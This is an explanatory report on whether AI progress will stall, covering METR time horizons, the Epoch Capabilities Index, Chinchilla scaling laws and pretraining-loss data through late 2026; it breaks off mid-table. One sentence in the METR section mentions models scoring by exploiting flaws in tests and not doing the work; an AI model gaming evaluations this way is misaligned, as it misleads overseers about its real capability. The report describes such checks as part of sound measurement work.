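# Will AI progress stall? How to test the prediction against trends in capability, inputs and cost

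## What does it mean to say that AI progress will stall?

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) comes from deep learning, in which a computer program learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The program, or model, contains a very large set of numbers that training adjusts whenever the model makes a mistake. Since about 2010, such models have gone from labelling photographs to writing software and proving theorems. For much of that time, some researchers, journalists and investors have predicted that the improvement would soon stop, or that it would never pay for itself. This prediction is usually shortened to "AI progress will stall", which covers several different claims. Evidence for one claim often has little bearing on the others.

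### Basic concepts

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. GPT-6 Astra, made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was one in September 2026. *The Work Now Within Reach*, by OpenAI's finance chief (Friar, 2026), lists software engineering, science and operating computers among the model's strengths.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. The word can also mean the chips that perform them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with more than 100 expert contributors, says the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by 2025. A machine doing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to do that many.

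A large part of this compute goes into pretraining, the first and broadest stage, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, images and other data. If the model gives "Paris" a low probability after "the capital of France is", training adjusts the model's parameters to make "Paris" more likely. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Mathematics suits this method because a program can check the answers. If the model attempts an equation a hundred times, training reinforces the few attempts that reach the right solution.

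Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses each time it answers a question. A model can use more of it by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something dark that lives high up until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once gave "sugar cube", while one that reasoned first tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean.

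Algorithmic progress is any improvement in method that gets the same result from less compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than the company's earlier GPT-4.5, yet it scored higher on a range of benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models from different years.

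Most benchmarks give a percentage, but the research organisation METR gives a length of time. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the longest horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could finish in two hours. Someone who knew the project well might need much less time.

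### Five claims under one word

People who predict a stall may mean any of the following:

1. Capability stops rising, or nearly so, for some stated period. This is a stall in the strict sense.
2. Capability keeps rising, but clearly more slowly than before. This is a slowdown.
3. An input to AI development, such as compute or data, stops growing.
4. Present methods will never produce general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a skilled human.
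5. AI companies, or the people who fund them, lose money.

A stall is very different from a slowdown. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the intergovernmental OECD, quantifies both, starting from the longest software time horizon then available to it, 137 minutes. In its stall scenario, the horizon doubles once more, to about 4.6 hours, and stays there. In its slowdown scenario, the horizon keeps doubling, but each doubling takes 30% longer than the last. If the first takes seven months, the next three take roughly 9, 12 and 15. After three and a half years, a steady seven-month trend would have multiplied the horizon by 64. The slowing trend would have multiplied it by about 15, to around 34 hours, which is most of a working week and far longer than the 4.6 hours in the stall scenario. Both patterns have occurred in other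 technologies. Airliner speeds rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots, whereas antibiotic discovery continued at a lower rate after its best decades.

AI could have large effects even if its capabilities improve more slowly. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains two scenarios in which progress slows. In one, few organisations adopt AI and little changes, while in the other, organisations adopt it widely and many workers lose their jobs to it.

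AI capability can keep rising after one input stops growing, because AI development has more than one input. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, multiplies three yearly growth factors. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, investment in computing hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make a given amount of compute go about 3 times as far. The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which the study rounds down to 10. If investment stayed flat, the factor of 2.5 would become 1, and the product would still be 4.5. That would be a large drop in the growth rate, and capability might well rise more slowly, but it would not have stalled. The figure of 4.5 may be too high, since it assumes that algorithms would improve as fast as before, and researchers need compute to find and test new ones.

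The phrase "hitting a wall" can also mean different things. *AI in 2030*, a report Google DeepMind commissioned from the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes several versions. In the most drastic, the scaling laws fail. These are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. In a milder version, the formulas hold but models disappoint on actual tasks. In the mildest, models improve as expected, but further growth gets harder because money, electricity, chips or data are scarce. Epoch AI found little public evidence that the formulas were failing and judged benchmark results to be roughly on trend. It accepted that growth was getting harder but found no obstacle that would clearly stop it before 2030.

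The claim about general intelligence differs from the others because it concerns how far a method can go, not how fast it improves. In *We could hit a wall* (2026), an article on the risks of AI investment, one researcher likens building ever larger models to trying to reach the moon with taller ladders. He may be right even if models continue to improve considerably. Epoch AI concedes that trends in compute cannot be used to predict when general intelligence will arrive, partly because models had made little visible progress on some tasks. Its example in 2025 was proving a substantial new theorem without help. Friar reports that by September 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. One theorem does not amount to general intelligence, but it shows that this gap was not a permanent limit of the method.

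A financial bust in AI and a stall in capability could each happen without the other. Suppose an AI developer signs contracts for computing capacity, expecting its revenue to triple every year for three years, a 27-fold rise. Its models improve on schedule and customers like them, but revenue only doubles each year. After three years it has risen eightfold, to less than a third of what the company planned for. The company may default and its lenders may lose a lot of money, even though capability hasn't stalled. Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* overlooks this possibility when it moves directly from reports that larger training runs were becoming less effective to the idea that an "AI bubble" might deflate.

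Conversely, the use of AI could spread even if frontier capability stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and $15,000 in eight. Small firms could then afford work that only a few laboratories can afford now. It is less clear that investors would benefit, because Genewein and colleagues also expect suppliers of such work to become interchangeable, and interchangeable suppliers rarely earn high profits.

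### The loop from revenue to capability

The five claims are logically separate, but the things they describe affect one another. AI companies spend revenue and investors' money on compute, data and researchers. These make models more capable, which attracts paying customers. The revenue from those customers, and investment made in the hope of more, pay for the next round of spending.

OpenAI describes its own business as this kind of loop. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reports that the company's compute, measured by the electrical power behind it, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion, which is close to $10 billion per gigawatt in every year. Friar infers that more compute would have brought in more revenue sooner. The figures could equally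 mean that demand drives compute, since a company that expects demand will buy compute to meet it, and Friar writes that OpenAI commits capital in stages as demand appears. The figures also cover only three years, come from a company that sells AI, and leave out what the compute cost. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) adds to the loop that as the price of AI falls, more tasks become worth giving to it, and adoption grows.

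Most arguments for a stall come down to a prediction that one link in this loop will break.

| Link | How it could break | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Money buys compute | Chip factories, power grids or builders cannot keep up with orders | Growth in the supply of chips, electricity and data centres |
| Money buys data | Good human-written text runs out and nothing replaces it | The remaining stock of text, and how well models learn from data that other models generate |
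| Compute and data raise capability | Each further increase buys a smaller gain | What larger training runs have delivered so far |
| Researchers raise capability | Easy discoveries run out, or new ideas need more compute than anyone has | The pace of algorithmic progress, and how far AI speeds up research |
| Capability brings revenue | Good scores do not become useful work, or prices fall faster than use grows | Prices at fixed performance, and results in real workplaces |
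| Revenue pays for the next round | Costs outgrow revenue and investors withdraw | Company accounts and investment plans |

A failure at the bottom of the table can lead to one at the top. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute for a current frontier training run costs roughly $500 million, and they expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If this spending doesn't produce revenue, they argue, companies may cut back sharply. Training compute, which has grown about fivefold a year, would then grow much more slowly, and further capability gains would depend more on algorithms. Investors' losses are therefore not evidence of a stall when they occur, but they could help cause a slowdown later.

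The loop does not depend entirely on AI revenue. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft can pay for data centres with profits from their older businesses, as *We could hit a wall* points out, so spending can exceed AI revenue for some time. Part of the gain in capability also feeds directly back into research. Friar reports that by August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of effort by AI agents for every day of human work, though people still chose the research priorities and judged the results. It is hard to say how much this speeds up the research, because a day of an agent's effort may not be equivalent to a day of a person's.

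### Measure, threshold and date

In late 2024, after reports that OpenAI's next large model had disappointed, the news agency AFP collected opinions from both sides in *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, published by Hürriyet Daily News. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face thought that the "bigger is better" approach "was bound to hit a limit eventually" and that the limit was now showing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "there is no wall". Neither named anything an observer could check a year later. Luccioni's "eventually" allows any amount of progress before the limit arrives, and Altman didn't say what would count as a wall.

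A testable claim needs a measure, a threshold on that measure and a date. The OECD stall scenario has all three, since it says that time horizons on software tasks will not rise above 4.6 hours at any time up to 2030. Hobbs and colleagues offered it as an illustration and attached no probability to it, but it can be checked like a forecast, and it has already failed. The Government Office for Science gives a horizon of 12 hours by February 2026, the month in which the OECD paper came out. The comparison is rough because METR had revised its set of tasks in January, but 12 hours is more than two and a half times the supposed plateau. This rules out a plateau at 4.6 hours on these tasks, but not one at 50 hours or one in robotics. Those would be new claims and would need to be stated separately.

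*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, comes close to making a testable claim about a slowdown. It estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of compute and can no longer expand so quickly. The prediction includes a measure, a date and a reason, but it doesn't say how slow growth must be to count as "slower". Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 3.6 months, and threefold growth means one every 7.6 months, so the test could be whether the doubling time over the whole of 2027 is longer than six months.

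The choice of measure can determine whether progress appears to stall. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that benchmark scores must flatten as they approach 100%, even if models keep improving. He also compares two popular charts of the same period. Progress looks like a gently rising straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks, but curves upwards when measured in time horizons. He concludes that no existing scale shows how much better one model is than another, only that it probably is better. That is a strong conclusion, and it weakens confident claims of acceleration as much as claims of a stall. It matters less for a claim about one named measure, such as "the horizon will stay below 50 hours until 2028", which is true or false whether or not hours are the right unit of intelligence.

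Claims about money need the same treatment. *Is the AI industry in a bubble* suggests that a bubble has burst when the shares of a chosen set of companies, such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, fall by a certain percentage for a certain time, but it leaves both numbers open. A fall of 20% for a month is common among technology shares and a fall of 80% for two years is rare, so the choice of numbers could determine whether a bubble counts as having burst.

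## How would a slowdown show up in measurements of capability?

Benchmark scores flatten near 100% even if models keep improving, an effect researchers call saturation. Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount every year and its score follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that test designers commonly use. A score that starts at 27% would rise to 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% over the next five years. The yearly gain falls from 23 points to 3 because the model already answers most of the questions correctly.

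*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) observes that benchmarks are saturating faster and faster. It also notes that the makers of some benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, keep only questions that the best models of the day get wrong. Scores then start near zero and can climb steeply for a while, which makes progress look more sudden than it was. A slowdown in AI as a whole would have to show up on a measure that can compare models released years apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon are two attempts at such a measure.

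### Joining many benchmarks into one score

The ECI rests on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the usual formula for one question:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is half a unit higher, the chance is 62% when a = 1 and 82% when a = 3. A question with high discrimination therefore separates models well only if their abilities are close to its difficulty.

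As Lewis explains, the ECI applies this formula to whole benchmarks, with the benchmark score in place of the chance of a correct answer. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce all the known scores. This lets the ECI compare models that never took the same test, and keep measuring progress with harder benchmarks when old ones saturate. Suppose model A scores 50% and model B scores 88% on an old benchmark, while B scores 27% and model C scores 73% on a newer, harder one. If both benchmarks have a discrimination of 1, B is two units above A and C is two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, although they share no benchmark.

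Epoch AI's capability scale has an arbitrary zero point and unit size. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. These scores show no sign of a slowdown, since they rose 20 points in the first 14 months and 24 in the next 15, or about 1.4 and then 1.6 points a month. Fable 5.2 also scored above the trend for earlier reasoning models, though a single model is weak evidence of a new trend.

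### Measuring difficulty in hours

The first version of METR's time horizon, described by Kwa and colleagues, used 170 tasks in three groups: 66 steps lasting 1 to 30 seconds, 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that took between a minute and about 30 hours, and 7 machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One 56-minute task was to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and to write a program that does it. An eight-hour task was to make a program for testing share-trading strategies run 30 times faster.

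The people METR timed generally had the same instructions and tools as the models. The original study drew on more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that took one person one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

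METR now runs each model six times on every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got the score by exploiting a flaw in the test and not by doing the work. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The fit gives each model its own h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6, a model would succeed on 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

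The horizon is an average over tasks that vary widely in how well they suit AI. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum, but METR can only measure one if it has enough tasks that the model fails. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In February it estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there were few very long tasks and that many of their lengths were guesses. By Cotra's count, the model solved 14 of the 19 software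 tasks longer than eight hours at least once. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the length at which its success rate falls to 50% lies near or beyond the end of the data, and small changes in a few results can move the estimate by many hours. By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that collection, so it could miss either a slowdown or an acceleration above that level.

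### Epoch AI's test for a change of pace

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether the pace of progress had changed. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Taking the logarithm turns a constant doubling time into a straight line, so steady progress is a straight line on all four. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure.

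| Curve | What it assumes about the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Global linear | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning models follow one straight line and other models follow another |
| Piecewise linear | The pace is constant, or changes once at a date chosen by the fit |
| Log-augmented linear | The pace rises, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
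| Power law | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | The pace becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. For the time horizon, it first fitted the curves to models released up to January 2024 and compared their predictions with later results. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and made new predictions, repeating this until it had used all the data. The first cut-off was June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by root-mean-square error over the six months after each cut-off. It also calculated errors for the next model alone and for 3, 9 and 12 months.

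The results could have depended on which models Epoch AI included, so it prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record on release, and another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Epoch AI also removed observations to see whether a different curve would fit the data best. Its broad conclusions stayed the same across these checks.

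The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The reasoning split gave the best forecasts on all three measures. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, began with a one-off jump in performance, and their trend was then about two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several of the upward-bending curves forecast nearly as well, so the test is good evidence that progress sped up but provides little information about the exact growth rate.

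Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, and a single straight line fitted the data best. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no outside tools, unlike the work that developers have recently emphasised in reinforcement learning. This result is also weaker than the other three because WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

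Epoch AI can't say which feature of reasoning models caused the acceleration. Within a few months, developers increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and trained models to reason in writing. All three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning, so progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

The test was better suited to finding an acceleration than a slowdown. Only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could have shown a lower rate after a break, and none of the eight curves levels off. This matters little for data in which progress sped up, but anyone repeating the test to look for a stall should add curves that level off.

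### The trend in November 2026

METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results as of 20 November 2026. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update also includes tasks that call for judgement, and models remain weaker on these than on coding.

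A rough calculation gives a slower rate. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about one hour, and it grew to 27 hours in 20 months. That is 4.75 doublings (2^4.75 ≈ 27), or one every 4.2 months on average. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would have reached about 47 hours.

The two figures can differ without either being wrong. The rough calculation uses only two models, and either could lie above or below the general trend, whereas a fitted trend uses every model in the chosen period. Small changes to either endpoint also change the result. Kwa and colleagues put the March 2025 figure at around 50 minutes, and starting from that instead of one hour would shorten the doubling time to 4.0 months. METR plots models by release date, so if the 27-hour model had come out in September, the period from the one-hour starting point would be 18 months and the doubling time 3.8 months.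 The task collection also changed, so an hour on the old one may not be exactly comparable with an hour on the new one.

The choice of period can matter more than any of these. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days (4.4 months) in the first part of 2025. In early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* estimated tenfold yearly growth, which matches METR's November figure. The pace therefore rose until about the end of 2025 and seems to have held roughly steady through 2026. The post also forecast a slowdown for 2026 or 2027, which had not appeared by November.

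The doubling time is also more trustworthy than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, and counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because growth depends only on the ratios between horizons, and these stay the same when every horizon is wrong by the same factor. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which might have made those tasks look too short and so changed the doubling time.

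Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, it finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises nearly in step with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

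This could make steady progress appear to speed up in the range from 2 to 30 minutes and then slow down. If the frontier reached 50 minutes in March 2025 after doubling every 185 days, it was at about 10 minutes at the start of 2024, inside that range. Some of the speed-up in 2024 may therefore come from the scale. The fast growth since March 2025 is harder to explain this way, because the frontier had left that range by then.

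### Equal steps on an unequal scale

A more general objection is Lewis's conclusion that no existing scale shows how much better one model is than another. A claim that progress has slowed by half needs a scale with equal steps, like degrees Celsius. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12. If every hour counts equally, the seven-hour gain between them exceeds all previous AI progress. If every doubling counts equally, the gain was about 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight between one minute and five hours. The data cannot show which description is right.

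The ECI has the same difficulty because its units come from the logistic curve. Going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit only because of the formula, and another S-shaped curve might fit the scores equally well but space the models differently. Lewis considers this a fairly small problem for the broad trend, and worries more that people design and choose benchmarks to separate the models that exist at the time. If capability slowed while new benchmarks became sensitive to smaller differences, the two changes could partly cancel out, and the index might keep rising in a straight line. The formula can distinguish this from steady progress only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. For the same reason, Lewis thinks the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and time horizons could be a shared artefact of measurement, and doubts that one confirms the other.

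This objection affects a stall much less than a slowdown. A strict stall means that no new model beats the best existing one for a stated period, so checking for one requires only a scale that ranks models correctly. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change that ranking. A slowdown is a claim about the size of successive improvements, so it holds only for a named measure, such as the number of months the time horizon takes to double.

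### How long a slowdown could go unnoticed

A slowdown becomes visible once results fall further below the old trend than measurement error can explain. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, 5.5 times the central estimate. With errors that large, one new model's result could not rule out the old trend until the trend was 5.5 times the model's measured horizon. A test with more long tasks might reduce that factor to 2. The table shows how long each shortfall would take to build up if horizons had been doubling every 3.6 months.

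| What happens to the time horizon | Months until it is 2 times below trend | Months until it is 5.5 times below trend |
|---|---|---|
| It stops growing | 4 | 9 |
| Its doubling time rises to 7.2 months | 7 | 18 |
| Its doubling time rises by 30%, to 4.7 months | 16 | 38 |

A complete stall would become clear within a year even with poor measurements, while a mild slowdown could go unnoticed for more than three years. Results from several models would shorten these times, but by less than independent measurements would, because the models attempt the same tasks and any errors in the human timings affect all their results.

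Estimates of the ECI's growth rate suggest similar delays. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. If the pace had instead halved, an interval of the same relative width would run from about 0.33 to 0.75 times the old pace, which is clearly a slowdown. If the pace had fallen by a quarter, the interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.1 times, so it would still be possible that the pace had not changed.

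A trend also gives little warning of a plateau. Suppose that time horizons are following a logistic curve towards a ceiling of 270 hours. At 27 hours, the growth rate would still be 90% of its original value, and the doubling time would have lengthened only from 3.6 months to 4.0. About 11 months later, the horizon would be 135 hours and the growth rate would be half its original value. Extending the 3.6-month trend from 27 hours would have given a forecast of 243 hours, only 1.8 times the actual horizon. METR declines to fit logistic curves because tiny differences in early data can produce very different ceilings.

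METR's testing adds to the delay, because an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks and METR doesn't test every model. In mid-2026 its list had no result for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, among others. A few months without a new record may therefore mean that models have stopped improving, that no developer has released a major model, or that METR hasn't published its results yet.

Better measurements also take time and money. Having two people time each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take METR 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if every attempt succeeded. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a model with a 27-hour horizon would be followed by one with a 54-hour horizon in that time, and half of the new tasks might already be too easy by the time they were ready.

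## Do larger training runs bring smaller gains?

Yes, and they always have. The scaling laws that led companies to build larger models also predict that each tenfold increase in compute will remove less prediction error than the last. These shrinking gains, which some sceptics take as a sign that progress will soon stop, had not produced a slowdown in either the ECI or METR's time horizons by November 2026. So either small reductions in error matter more than they appear to, or something other than pretraining was improving the models.

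### The Chinchilla scaling law

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that Hoffmann's team built by following it. L is the loss, the model's average prediction error per token. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 10% gives 2.3. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure which word follows "My sister's name is". The second term is the error from having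 too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. A and B set the size of these two errors, and α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

Some of the original constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula.

| Constant | 2022 estimate | 2024 correction |
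|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Hoffmann's fitting program stopped too early, and the published paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rounding alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The old constants imply that a model should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected constants give about 20, which removes the contradiction and leaves the paper's main advice unchanged.

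Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute, C, must choose between a larger model (N) and more data (D). *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives the reducible loss, L − E, under the best choice as proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is −0.0952/0.62, or about −0.154. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70, which removes 30% of it. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left, or 21% of the original amount, and the one after that removes 15% of the original amount. With the corrected constants, each tenfold increase removes 34% of the remaining reducible loss.

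Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.974, of which only 0.157 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to 1.921, and a hundred times would lower it to 1.886. The second tenfold increase requires ten times as much added compute as the first and reduces the loss by about two-thirds as much.

This was already true of the smallest models in the study. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that a power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The line has no bend where returns begin to diminish and no point where they run out. A common explanation for why the gains continue, given in a reader's comment on Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), is that the world contains a vast number of rare things. After a model has learned what appears once in every hundred billion tokens, it can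 still learn what appears once in every trillion.

### Less error, longer tasks

A small fall in error can make a large difference to tasks with many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step right with probability p and fails the whole task if it makes one mistake. Its chance of completing H steps is p^H, so the task length at which it succeeds half the time is:

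H = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model that is 90% accurate at each step can manage about 7 steps. At 99% it can manage 69, and at 99.9% it can manage 693. A benchmark of single steps would show the improvement from 99% to 99.9% as a rise of less than one percentage point, although the model can do tasks ten times as long.

This effect is too weak to explain the growth in time horizons by itself. If errors per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, ten times the compute would cut them by 30% and make the longest feasible task 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 times as long. With training compute growing fivefold a year, task length would grow by 28% a year. The time horizons METR measures have grown threefold to tenfold a year. Errors on the steps that matter must therefore fall much faster than average loss, or most of the growth must come from something other than larger pretraining runs.

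The experiments by Sinha and colleagues point to one such cause. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as more words arrived. Almost every model got the first step right, but larger ones stayed accurate for longer. Even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Having their own earlier mistakes in the context made models more likely to make new ones. Extra size did not fix this, but reasoning before answering did. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

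### Did pretraining stall?

Diminishing returns lead to a stall only if compute also stops growing, loss stops falling at the rate the formula predicts, or lower loss stops making models more capable. Outsiders could do little to check the last two conditions in frontier models until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of training.

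*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time models began to solve open mathematical problems. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the later rate, loss falls more in nine months than it did in five years at the earlier rate. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) also concludes that the data show no plateau.

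The sceptics had a better case in 2024 and early 2025. Ord wrote in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that the scaling-up of pretraining had "stalled out", and OpenAI's figures show little change in loss between some of its main models of that period. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3, released in April 2025, had 0.902. However, loss can stay flat even when larger runs still work. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, companies often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because it will be cheaper to run, and they accept a higher loss in return.

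OpenAI's figures also show loss by date and not by compute. Larger runs, better algorithms or more suitable training data could each explain the fast fall in 2026, so we can't tell from these figures whether a tenfold increase in compute reduced loss by more than it used to. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post by a company that builds coding models, gives loss by compute. As training grew from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ operations in tenfold steps, loss on private code fell from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte, gains of 0.024, 0.020 and 0.008. Under the Chinchilla exponent, each gain should be about 70% of the one before, but the last was only 40%. Magic's mathematics test shows a similar drop, with gains of 0.120, 0.123 and 0.060. One disappointing run could have many causes, such as poorly chosen settings. If a run of 10²⁵ operations also fell short, that would be better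 evidence that this recipe was becoming less effective as compute grew.

Lower loss still seems to make models more capable. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with data from Anthropic. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report, lists some of the figures, with capability measured on Anthropic's internal index.

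| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
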